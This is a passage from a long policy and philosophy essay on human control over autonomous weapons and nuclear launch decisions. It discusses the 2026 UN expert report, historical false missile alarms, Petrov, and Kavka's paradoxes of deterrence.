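| 20 seconds to approve each target | Only if the software or the picture reveals it | Perhaps nobody, if the officers cannot interpret the score |
| Strict limits, without approval of each strike | Not unless someone recalls the munitions, but the limits make such an encounter much less likely | The planners, if they know the area and have read the test results |
| Five seconds to cancel each strike | Not the first time, though the supervisor can prevent later attacks | The people who decided that five seconds was enough |

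Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to government experts in March, argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. This is right about the supervisor, who is not to blame for failing to save the first ambulance. But the people who gave her five seconds to use her veto had months to think about it. If they knew the veto would be useless, they are responsible for relying on it, just as the driver with epilepsy is responsible for getting behind the wheel.

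### From the 2019 principles to the 2026 report

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Convention does not deal with nuclear command, which the UN General Assembly took up in resolution 80/23. The parties first agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and later set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They decide by consensus, so a text passes if no government objects.

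In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. One states that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify how much control a commander needs.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, extended the principle to cover responsibility as well as accountability. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). One can read this as the philosophical claim that it is never appropriate to blame a machine, or as the legal rule that nobody may escape their duties by pointing to a machine. Governments can accept the legal rule without settling whether Sparrow or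 List is right about machines. Neither reading determines which person has to answer for a particular death.

The December draft was more specific about control. Under it, states were to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon was also not to significantly change its own mission, including by learning during use, without human intervention. This is close to the arrangement with strict limits and a way to recall the munitions. But the draft was provisional, and the group treated no part of it as agreed until there was consensus on the whole.

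The group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) on 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. He did not repeat the sentence about machines, so we can't tell from his summary whether the December wording survived unchanged.

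OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean peace campaigner who attended the session, includes one adopted sentence on human judgement. Under that sentence, however control is exercised, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ..." with the law of armed conflict, and to implement them in practice. Ireland and Norway pushed for it for several days. It does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander could satisfy it by working out which limits would protect ambulances and imposing them, but not by approving whatever appeared on a screen.

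The negotiators also argued about word order. According to OhmyNews, the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgment and control". Egypt objected that if control came first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. Brazil, China, Ireland, Norway and Pakistan also preferred the original order, but the American version prevailed. The added sentence largely answers Egypt's objection, since a safety device cannot decide which precautions an attack needs.

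Delegations also disagreed over which weapons the report covers. It appears to leave out weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. Pakistan feared that the phrase might include a group defined only by a profile, such as everyone in uniform carrying a gun, even though the machine would then select the individuals. Pakistan, the ICRC and several other delegations proposed "group of specific targets" instead, but the proposal failed. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record before the adoption that the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. He said the report still covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class. On his reading, it covers the munitions in the ambulance case, because the commander specified only military vehicles.

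### What the experts removed

Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The table combines Human Rights Watch's list of what the report lost with the chairman's explanation of his revised draft of 3 September, which appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

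| Provision in an earlier draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Due regard for ethical considerations | The adopted report does not mention them |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | The adopted report does not mention them |
| A duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully, with narrow exceptions | The chairman removed it on 3 September |
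| References to design and development | The adopted report does not contain them |
| Compliance with international law in general | Human Rights Watch says the report covers only the law of armed conflict |

The December draft does not contain the word "traceability", and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants in a January consultation noticed that such terms were missing. By July the draft required traceability, and the ICRC urged governments to keep it. On 3 September In den Bosch said that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the draft as agreed legal language, but that he had kept and clarified them because they mattered to many others. The final negotiations removed the four terms in the table, including traceability.

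In engineering, traceability usually means that an investigator can reconstruct what a system did and why. The tracing condition, by contrast, requires a person who understands the system beforehand. The two are related because without records it may be impossible to establish what the munition detected or what the commander could have known about it. Governments did not agree that armies should keep such records, though the report does not prevent them from doing so.

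The report also requires less understanding than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that ensuring that people understand a weapon is difficult, so his draft required only that its use and effects "can be understood". He described the adopted report in the same way. A munition with a clear manual that nobody has read would meet this requirement but not the tracing condition.

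The reference to ethical considerations was brief, but it would have shown commanders that legality was not the only question. The law allows some attacks that a decent person might refuse to make, such as shooting the soldier Orwell saw holding up his trousers.

The chairman said the provision on making and transferring unlawful weapons was removed because some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

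### No new standard?

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's representative said that the report's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing" law, according to the United Nations transcript. She said they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control either. Türkiye takes "must" in the report to describe only obligations that each state already has. This reading could make a practical difference because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains rules on precautions. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

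Türkiye cannot decide by itself what the report means for everyone else. But the report is not a treaty, as several governments that liked it better than Türkiye did, including France and Portugal, also said during the session. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The doubt is reasonable because governments accepted the same words but expected them to lead to quite different things.

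### What governments and the ICRC want

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for two additions, one of them a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them.

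The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A munition that recognises buses cannot detect who is inside. A tank's military nature does not change, so a weapon restricted to tanks is more likely to track the reason for the attack. The rule would not have saved the ambulance, which the munition mistook for a military vehicle, but it would rule out target profiles that are likely to cause errors about how an object is being used.

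By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, or about 55%. Austria told the preparatory meeting that states need common rules because differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. The UN General Assembly had already stressed, in resolution 80/57, the importance of people in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability".

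The United States opposes a binding treaty and says existing law is adequate. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for instance by making weapons more accurate. Its policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop.

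Under the directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some supervised weapons are exempt, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or prompt the operator for instructions.

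These rules come fairly close to tracking and tracing, and they are more detailed than much of what the experts agreed. Their weakness is that the department that wants a weapon also decides how much human judgement is "appropriate" for it, and the United States can change the policy without anyone else's consent.

Russia told the same preparatory meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm in war. Russia agreed that human control is important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose the form it takes. It also argued that discussing the subject outside the Convention would be counterproductive.

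Russia and the United States are right that the law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Much of the experts' text restates such rules, which is why the ICRC wants additions. It also makes sense for control to vary, since a ship under missile attack cannot use the same procedure as a patrol in a town. But if every state sets its own minimum, one could describe the five-second veto as human control, and its critics would have no agreed standard for showing it was wrong. A treaty could set that standard without requiring the same procedure for every weapon.

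### The November 2026 decision

The parties met in Geneva in November for the Convention's Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Africanews reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could block the proposal.

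The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will also recommend its legal force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that this could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

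The mandate goes further than discussing possible elements, because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But governments that oppose a treaty conceded very little, since they can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, in a forum where no government has a veto. Earlier treaties on anti-personnel mines, in 1997, and cluster munitions, in 2008, were negotiated this way. Both ban the weapons outright for the states that joined, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither.

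## Why is the scale of nuclear harm said to require a human decision?

Compared with the disputes in Geneva, there is more agreement about nuclear weapons, at least about the last step before a launch. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer decide to launch them. People usually justify this by pointing to the number of deaths, but they can have at least five different arguments in mind:

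1. Nobody can undo a nuclear war or learn from it in time for the next one.
2. There has been almost no nuclear war, so nobody can train or test a machine on it.
3. Only a leader who is accountable to a nation has the authority to risk its destruction.
4. People sometimes refuse to do terrible things, and a machine may not.
5. No machine could answer for so many deaths.

Each argument needs a premise besides the number of deaths, and some of those premises count against human deciders too.

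### Counting expected deaths

Suppose that a nuclear launch by mistake would kill 100 million people. A machine in charge of the decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making that mistake in any year, and a human leader is ten times less reliable. All these figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. They give these expected deaths:

| Who decides | Chance of a mistaken launch in a year | Expected deaths a year if a launch kills 100 million | Expected deaths a year if a launch kills 1 billion |
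|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The machine does better in both columns, as the human would if the human were more reliable. Greater scale makes it more important to choose whichever makes fewer errors, but does not affect which one that is.

Someone who wants to require a human decision therefore also has to argue that humans make fewer of these mistakes, that nobody can find out how many a machine would make, or that a human decision is worth having even if it is less reliable. The last argument gets harder to defend as the possible harm grows. Requiring the less reliable human would add about one expected death every eleven years if a mistake would kill 1,000 people, but about 9,000 every year if it would kill 100 million.

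The table leaves out the opposite mistake, failing to respond to a real attack. Fear of that mistake is the main motive for automating retaliation. The calculation also equates a small chance of catastrophe with a steady loss of 1,000 lives a year. This is questionable because a country that loses 1,000 people a year to a faulty machine can notice the fault and repair it, but the country might not survive a nuclear war to do so.

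### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A leader who launches nuclear missiles cannot call them back, whereas the commander in the ambulance case could ground her remaining munitions. Waiting is usually less final, because a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack has destroyed its bases. It makes sense to demand much stronger evidence before taking an option that rules out all the others.

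This is a good argument for a decider who is slow to launch, but people are not always slow, and engineers can build slowness into a machine. They could require confirmation from several sensors, or design software that can block a launch but never start one.

### Machines that nobody can test

The only two nuclear attacks in war took place in August 1945, both against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lin points out that people can recognise a machine's bad outputs only if they can check them against the truth. He thinks this makes AI much less suitable for judging an enemy's intentions than for a task like predicting when a missile part will fail.

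*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on AI advice in nuclear crises, opens with a fictional president asking an AI called Prometheus for options. It recommends a demonstration strike with "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness". Nobody can check that figure against past results, because there have been no demonstration strikes. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain by looking back over a hundred such forecasts and counting the wet days.

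Testing the machine in the table would be just as difficult. If mistakes occur at random, an army would have to run it for about 300,000 years without a mistake to be 95% confident that the annual risk of one was below 1 in 100,000. Simulated crises would take less time but would include only the faults that somebody had thought to simulate.

The human record is short too. False warnings of missile attack go back at least to 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. No leader has launched by mistake in the roughly 65 years since. By the same reasoning, that record is compatible with an annual risk as high as 4.5%, or 4.5 million expected deaths a year. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a machine would be safer, but it does not show that people are safe. The record gives people a modest advantage at most, because they have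 handled real alarms without launching and no machine has yet handled one alone.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks. In a year without an attack, it has a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm. Over 100,000 such years, the average results would be these:

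| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with an attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Years without an attack | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the probability that an alarm signals an attack is

99 ÷ 1,098 ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

The odds are about ten to one that an alarm is false, but a leader who knew only that the system detects 99% of attacks might think it was almost certainly genuine.

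If a second system is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first system's, an alarm from both raises the probability of an attack from 9% to about 91%. If the second system shows nothing, the probability falls back to 1 in 1,000, where it was before the first alarm. But if both systems take their data from the same faulty computer, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 9%.

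The political situation also matters. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 20, a single alarm makes an attack about 84% likely. Software can do this arithmetic faster than a frightened official, who is more likely to forget how rare attacks are. But somebody has to supply the starting probability, and there is no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate it.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

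At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Colonel William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the attack, and Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

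The story of Brzezinski's call comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes alongside declassified documents. Daryl Kimball, an arms control campaigner, dates the call to a later alarm, on 3 June 1980 (Kimball 2019). The November 1979 alarm is well documented. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, meant for testing the computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, had somehow got into the live display. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

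Odom had his own scare five weeks earlier, when the Pentagon woke him to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That autumn he argued against plans to launch American missiles as soon as electronic warnings arrived. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway.

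NORAD's computers raised three more false alarms in May and June 1980. They regularly sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and on 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos, so first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be approaching. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault returned three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum, records that some crews started their engines again. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted to Carter that engineers could not make it fail again in tests. Brown told Carter to expect more false alarms but said "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action.

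Those safeguards did work, mainly because people compared the alarm with what the radars and satellites showed. Lin believes that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic simulation includes everything the sensors would show during a real attack. He is right if the AI received its data from the contaminated computer, but a general who saw only that computer's display would have made the same mistake. People caught the error because they could check sensors that the simulation had not reached, and engineers could give a machine that access too.

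Opinions differ on how close these alarms came to causing a war. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War*, Peter Huessy uses a Senate committee's report to argue that they did not come close. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with an alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been worse. Soviet officers could also have noticed the American bombers getting ready and raised their own alert. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

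Huessy can point out that the checks held every time, but five alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 are too few to show that the checks are reliable. Even if each alarm had carried a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war, all five would have passed safely about 59% of the time. Timing, which concerns Sagan, also affects these odds, since the same alarm is far more believable in a crisis.

### Stanislav Petrov

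On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow where a computer analysed satellite data for signs of American missile launches. The computer reported one launch, then four more. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were terrible. Petrov decided that the warning was a false alarm.

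According to Physics Today, Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off cloud tops for a launch, and that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

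Many people treat Petrov's case as proof that machines must not make these decisions. Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who commanded a nuclear mission wing, writes in Stars and Stripes that an AI "might have followed protocol blindly". *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes human judgement as irreplaceable, based on the alarms of 1979 and 1983 and one in 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket.

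Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. He had to decide what to tell his superiors, who might have waited for radar confirmation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack. A report from Petrov might therefore not have started a war, but passing a false alarm to leaders who had only minutes to act, at such a tense time, would have been very dangerous.

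A machine could also have used Petrov's reasons. A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, or that radar must support a satellite warning. A present-day language model might well produce both points unprompted, although nobody knows how reliably it would do so in a real crisis. But the designers in 1983 had left out those rules, and Petrov had the relevant knowledge. The best argument the case provides for involving a person is that even thorough designers will overlook something, and a person with other sources of knowledge may notice it.

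One good judgement is very weak evidence of how often people judge well. Even if officers accepted 1 false alarm in 10 as real, any particular officer would still have a 90% chance of judging a false alarm correctly. The surviving stories are also biased, because if someone in Petrov's position had decided wrongly and war had followed, there might be nobody left to write about it. Other people have been less sceptical than Petrov. Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation, and the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado trusted their screen.

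### Who could answer for a hundred million deaths?

In *AI In The Line Of Fire*, the president reflects that Prometheus has "no history to answer to". Maness writes that the president must bear the moral weight of using nuclear weapons and is accountable to "God, the American people, and world history". No existing machine could answer for a hundred million deaths, and it is not obvious that a president could.

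A president who recklessly started a nuclear war would be to blame for every death. But holding the president accountable requires people who can demand an explanation, and most of them could be dead, along with the president. No punishment would come close to matching the crime. The United States paid about $250,000 for each passenger killed on Iran Air Flight 655. At that rate, compensation for 100 million deaths would come to $25 trillion, most of what the American economy produces in a year. The war would probably also have destroyed the courts that could order this payment and the economy that could fund it.

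After a nuclear war, a human decider would give the survivors little more than someone to blame. That cannot justify a tenfold increase in the risk of war. Any good reason to require a human decision must therefore concern what a person can do before the launch. Defenders of the requirement can appeal to a leader's authority, the possibility of refusal, or the value of deliberation.

According to the appeal to authority, nobody may gamble with a nation's existence without a mandate from its people. This explains why a general may not start a nuclear war on his own initiative, and why a software company may not start one for him. But a president with a mandate could use it to approve a machine's instructions in advance, as presidents already approve war plans. Someone could reply that this power is personal, like a juror's vote. A juror may not send a substitute, however wise, because the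 defendant is entitled to the judgement of the people who heard the evidence. This is a reasonable view of what a president owes her own citizens, but it explains much less about what she owes people in other countries, who would probably be most of the dead and who never gave her any authority.

A more practical benefit of human involvement is that people can refuse a mistaken launch order. If the order has to pass through three people, any of whom could stop it, and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of refusing, the probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Three copies of one program would be no better than one, because they would all obey or all refuse. Lin also thinks that wisdom, compassion and mercy matter in these decisions, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war should probably not make them.

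However, armed forces try to make such refusals rare. Officers are supposed to stop unauthorised launches and carry out authorised ones, and an enemy who expected them to disobey might be harder to deter. Someone who might refuse a mistaken order might also refuse a justified one. The best answer is that leaders can often reconsider a wrongful refusal an hour later but can never undo a launch, so it can be worth having a person in the chain of command even if their conscience is rather unreliable.

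Deliberation is valuable when there is time for it. Maness cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy had almost two weeks to question his advisers and negotiate with Moscow. Carter would have had less than ten minutes. Lin imagines a system in which software does everything from processing sensor data to producing a high-confidence recommendation, and the leader only says yes or no. The leader is in the loop, but everything she knows comes from the machine, so she is effectively in the same position as the officer with 20 seconds for each target.

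How much time a leader has to deliberate depends partly on the weapons. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which puts pressure on leaders to launch them before they are destroyed. Lin notes that a country without such missiles would have no reason to launch on warning. Getting rid of them would probably do more to help a president deliberate than another promise that she will make the final decision.

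The strongest argument for a human decider may be that a government could require both a human and a machine to agree before any launch. If their mistakes were independent, the figures in the first table would imply a 1 in a billion chance that both would be wrong in the same year. Expected deaths would then be 0.1 a year, instead of 1,000 or 10,000 with only one of them deciding. Real mistakes would be less independent, because both might rely on the same false data. If the leader simply accepts whatever the machine reports, her agreement adds nothing. But if she has her own information and advice, she can reduce the risk even if she is much less reliable than the machine. The same reasoning supports adding a machine that can object to a president's order.

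### Does scale condemn the weapons?

Another possible conclusion is that neither humans nor machines should have this power. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues in Project Syndicate that leaving the final decision to a human would not make AI safe in nuclear systems. Her reasons are that leaders in a crisis are already rushed, people are bad at supervising machines, and better detection of hidden weapons could push governments to use their own early. She concludes that governments must eliminate nuclear weapons.

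The International Court of Justice (1996) partly supported this position in a non-binding advisory opinion, requested by the UN General Assembly, on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that the weapons' destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time" and could destroy all civilisation. The judges thought that using them seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but they also found, by eleven votes to three, that no law comprehensively bans them.

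The main answer was that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be illegal, but that the court could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie. Three of the seven who voted against it had also rejected the finding that there was no comprehensive ban, so they presumably thought the answer too lenient.

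Britain had argued that some nuclear attacks, such as the use of a small weapon against warships on the high seas, would kill few civilians. The judges replied that no government had specified when such an attack would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate. They declined to estimate that risk. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards complete nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

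The court was asked about the weapons, and its reasoning applies whether a person or a machine decides to use them. If an attack would be unlawful because nobody could confine its effects to military targets, it would still be unlawful if a president ordered it after careful thought. A human decision could still prevent such an attack, because the person could refuse to order it.

Supporters of nuclear deterrence also appeal to scale. Brad Roberts's introduction to *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a collection of essays by officials and former officials, describes two camps that seldom engage with each other. One believes the consequences of nuclear war make the weapons immoral to use or even possess. The other sees the weapons as an inescapable fact and believes governments have a duty to protect their people by deterring attack. In the same book, Michael May, a former director of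 a US nuclear weapons laboratory, takes an intermediate position. He thinks deterrence prevented a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but also leaves whole populations vulnerable to a mistaken decision or an accident, and cannot be considered moral by itself.

If the human decider in the first table is in charge, mistaken launches cause 10,000 expected deaths a year. To save more lives than that, nuclear weapons would have to reduce the annual chance of a war that kills 50 million people by more than 1 in 5,000. They would also have to offset the risk of deliberate use. They might well do both, and May could cite the decades without a direct war between the superpowers, but nobody can separate the effect of the weapons from that of alliances, trade and luck. Someone who thinks it wrong to threaten to kill civilians would object to the weapons even if they saved lives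 on balance.

Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk of a mistaken launch, which remains whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that Parke recommends, and while the weapons exist, governments must decide who can launch them and on what evidence. A government that keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes has already accepted some risk of killing millions by mistake, and it is responsible for that choice even if a conscientious president makes the final decision.

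## Is it worse to commit a machine to nuclear retaliation than to order it oneself?

A president who survives a nuclear attack has to decide whether to retaliate. An earlier government could have taken that decision away from her by building a machine that launches missiles once enemy bombs explode. Strategists have discussed such machines since at least 1960, mainly because a machine might carry out a threat that a sensible person would not.

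### The advantage of having no choice

Suppose an enemy has destroyed most of a country's cities. The country's surviving leader could fire the remaining missiles and kill 100 million people, almost none of whom had a say in the attack. This would not bring anyone back, so a decent leader might refrain. But an enemy who expects her to refrain has less reason not to attack in the first place.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has more reason to believe that it will fight. The philosopher Gregory Kavka notes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that, on Schelling's account, even being irrational or lacking information can help.

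Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The machine did well by most of these criteria, but nobody could control it. Kahn rejected it because a single failure of deterrence would kill too many people too automatically.

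A threat can work without being certain. Suppose an attacker compares what it would gain from an attack, *G*, with what it would lose if the victim retaliated, *L*. If the probability of retaliation is *p*, attacking is a bad bet whenever

*p* × *L* > *G*, or *p* > *G* ÷ *L*.

If an enemy would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as it would gain by attacking, any probability of retaliation above 5% is enough to deter it. A machine that raised the probability from 60% to 100% would make no difference to that enemy. The machine would matter only if the enemy otherwise thought retaliation very unlikely, or had almost as much to gain as to lose, perhaps because it expected to be attacked anyway.

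### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka asks whether it can be right to threaten a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. He considers a nation for which four things are true:

1. It probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people if it is to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
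4. If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The nation can't bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. Kavka admits that few real situations are like this, since bluffing is usually a promising option. He also assumes that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as it carries little or no risk of doing something inherently evil. He adds this limit so that even those who think it always wrong to kill the innocent can accept the assumption.

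Kavka draws three conclusions:

- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention, because she recognises conclusive reasons against retaliating.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, for example by undergoing a re-education programme that would make her vengeful.

The claim that it can be right to intend to retaliate, even when retaliating would be wrong, contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as if he had committed the murder, even if the neighbour happens to keep quiet. Kavka replies that an intention to retaliate can do good merely by influencing the enemy, because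 the nation forms it to prevent the attack that would lead it to retaliate.

But the man might also have resolved to kill his neighbour in order to stop the insults, and that would hardly excuse him. The nation differs from him in that it is trying to save millions of lives, so Kavka's argument depends on the threat being necessary to save them.

### Kenny, Gauthier and Lewis

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny accepts the principle and condemns nuclear deterrence because it involves an intention to kill innocent people. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational, carrying it out is rational too. The American philosopher David Lewis sides with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). The last column of the table shows what each position seems to imply about machines.

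| | May a nation form the intention? | May it retaliate if deterrence fails? | May it arm a machine to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny | No | No | Probably not, because whoever arms it means innocent people to die if an attack comes |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a rational leader would not need one |
| Kavka and Lewis | Yes | No | Possibly, and nobody would later have to order the killing |

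Gauthier is mainly concerned with what is rational and Kenny with what is moral, but Lewis points out that the two questions coincide if the nation's aims are good and urgent enough. Lewis rejects Gauthier's argument because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, and one can approve of the first without approving of the second. This seems right, because once the attack has happened, retaliation cannot prevent it, so the reason for forming the intention no longer applies.

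Brams and Kilgour, who analyse deterrence with game theory, think Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if a prior commitment ensures that the threat will be carried out. A machine could provide that commitment by removing the choice, but it would not make retaliation rational. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier no longer thinks it rational to carry out a failed threat if doing so leaves a person worse off than if she had never made it.

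### Responsibility for arming the machine

Kavka mentions that a nation can make its threat more credible by giving control of retaliation to someone eager for revenge or to a machine. Lewis describes officers who, to protect their country, have sincerely resolved to commit a useless massacre. He calls them a strange mixture of good and evil. A machine is morally attractive because the country could make the same threat without anyone having to become vengeful or murderous.

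Suppose a president arms a machine on Monday to retaliate with nuclear missiles if her country is attacked. An enemy attacks on Thursday and kills her, and an hour later the machine launches missiles that kill 100 million people. It may be that nobody alive at the time of the launch intended those deaths. But when the president armed the machine, she knew what it would do and could have left it off, so she had the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. She would be answering for her own action, unlike an official who accepts blame in advance for whatever a machine may do. The people who knowingly built the machine and the enemy leader who attacked would share responsibility for the deaths, but that would not make the president any less responsible.

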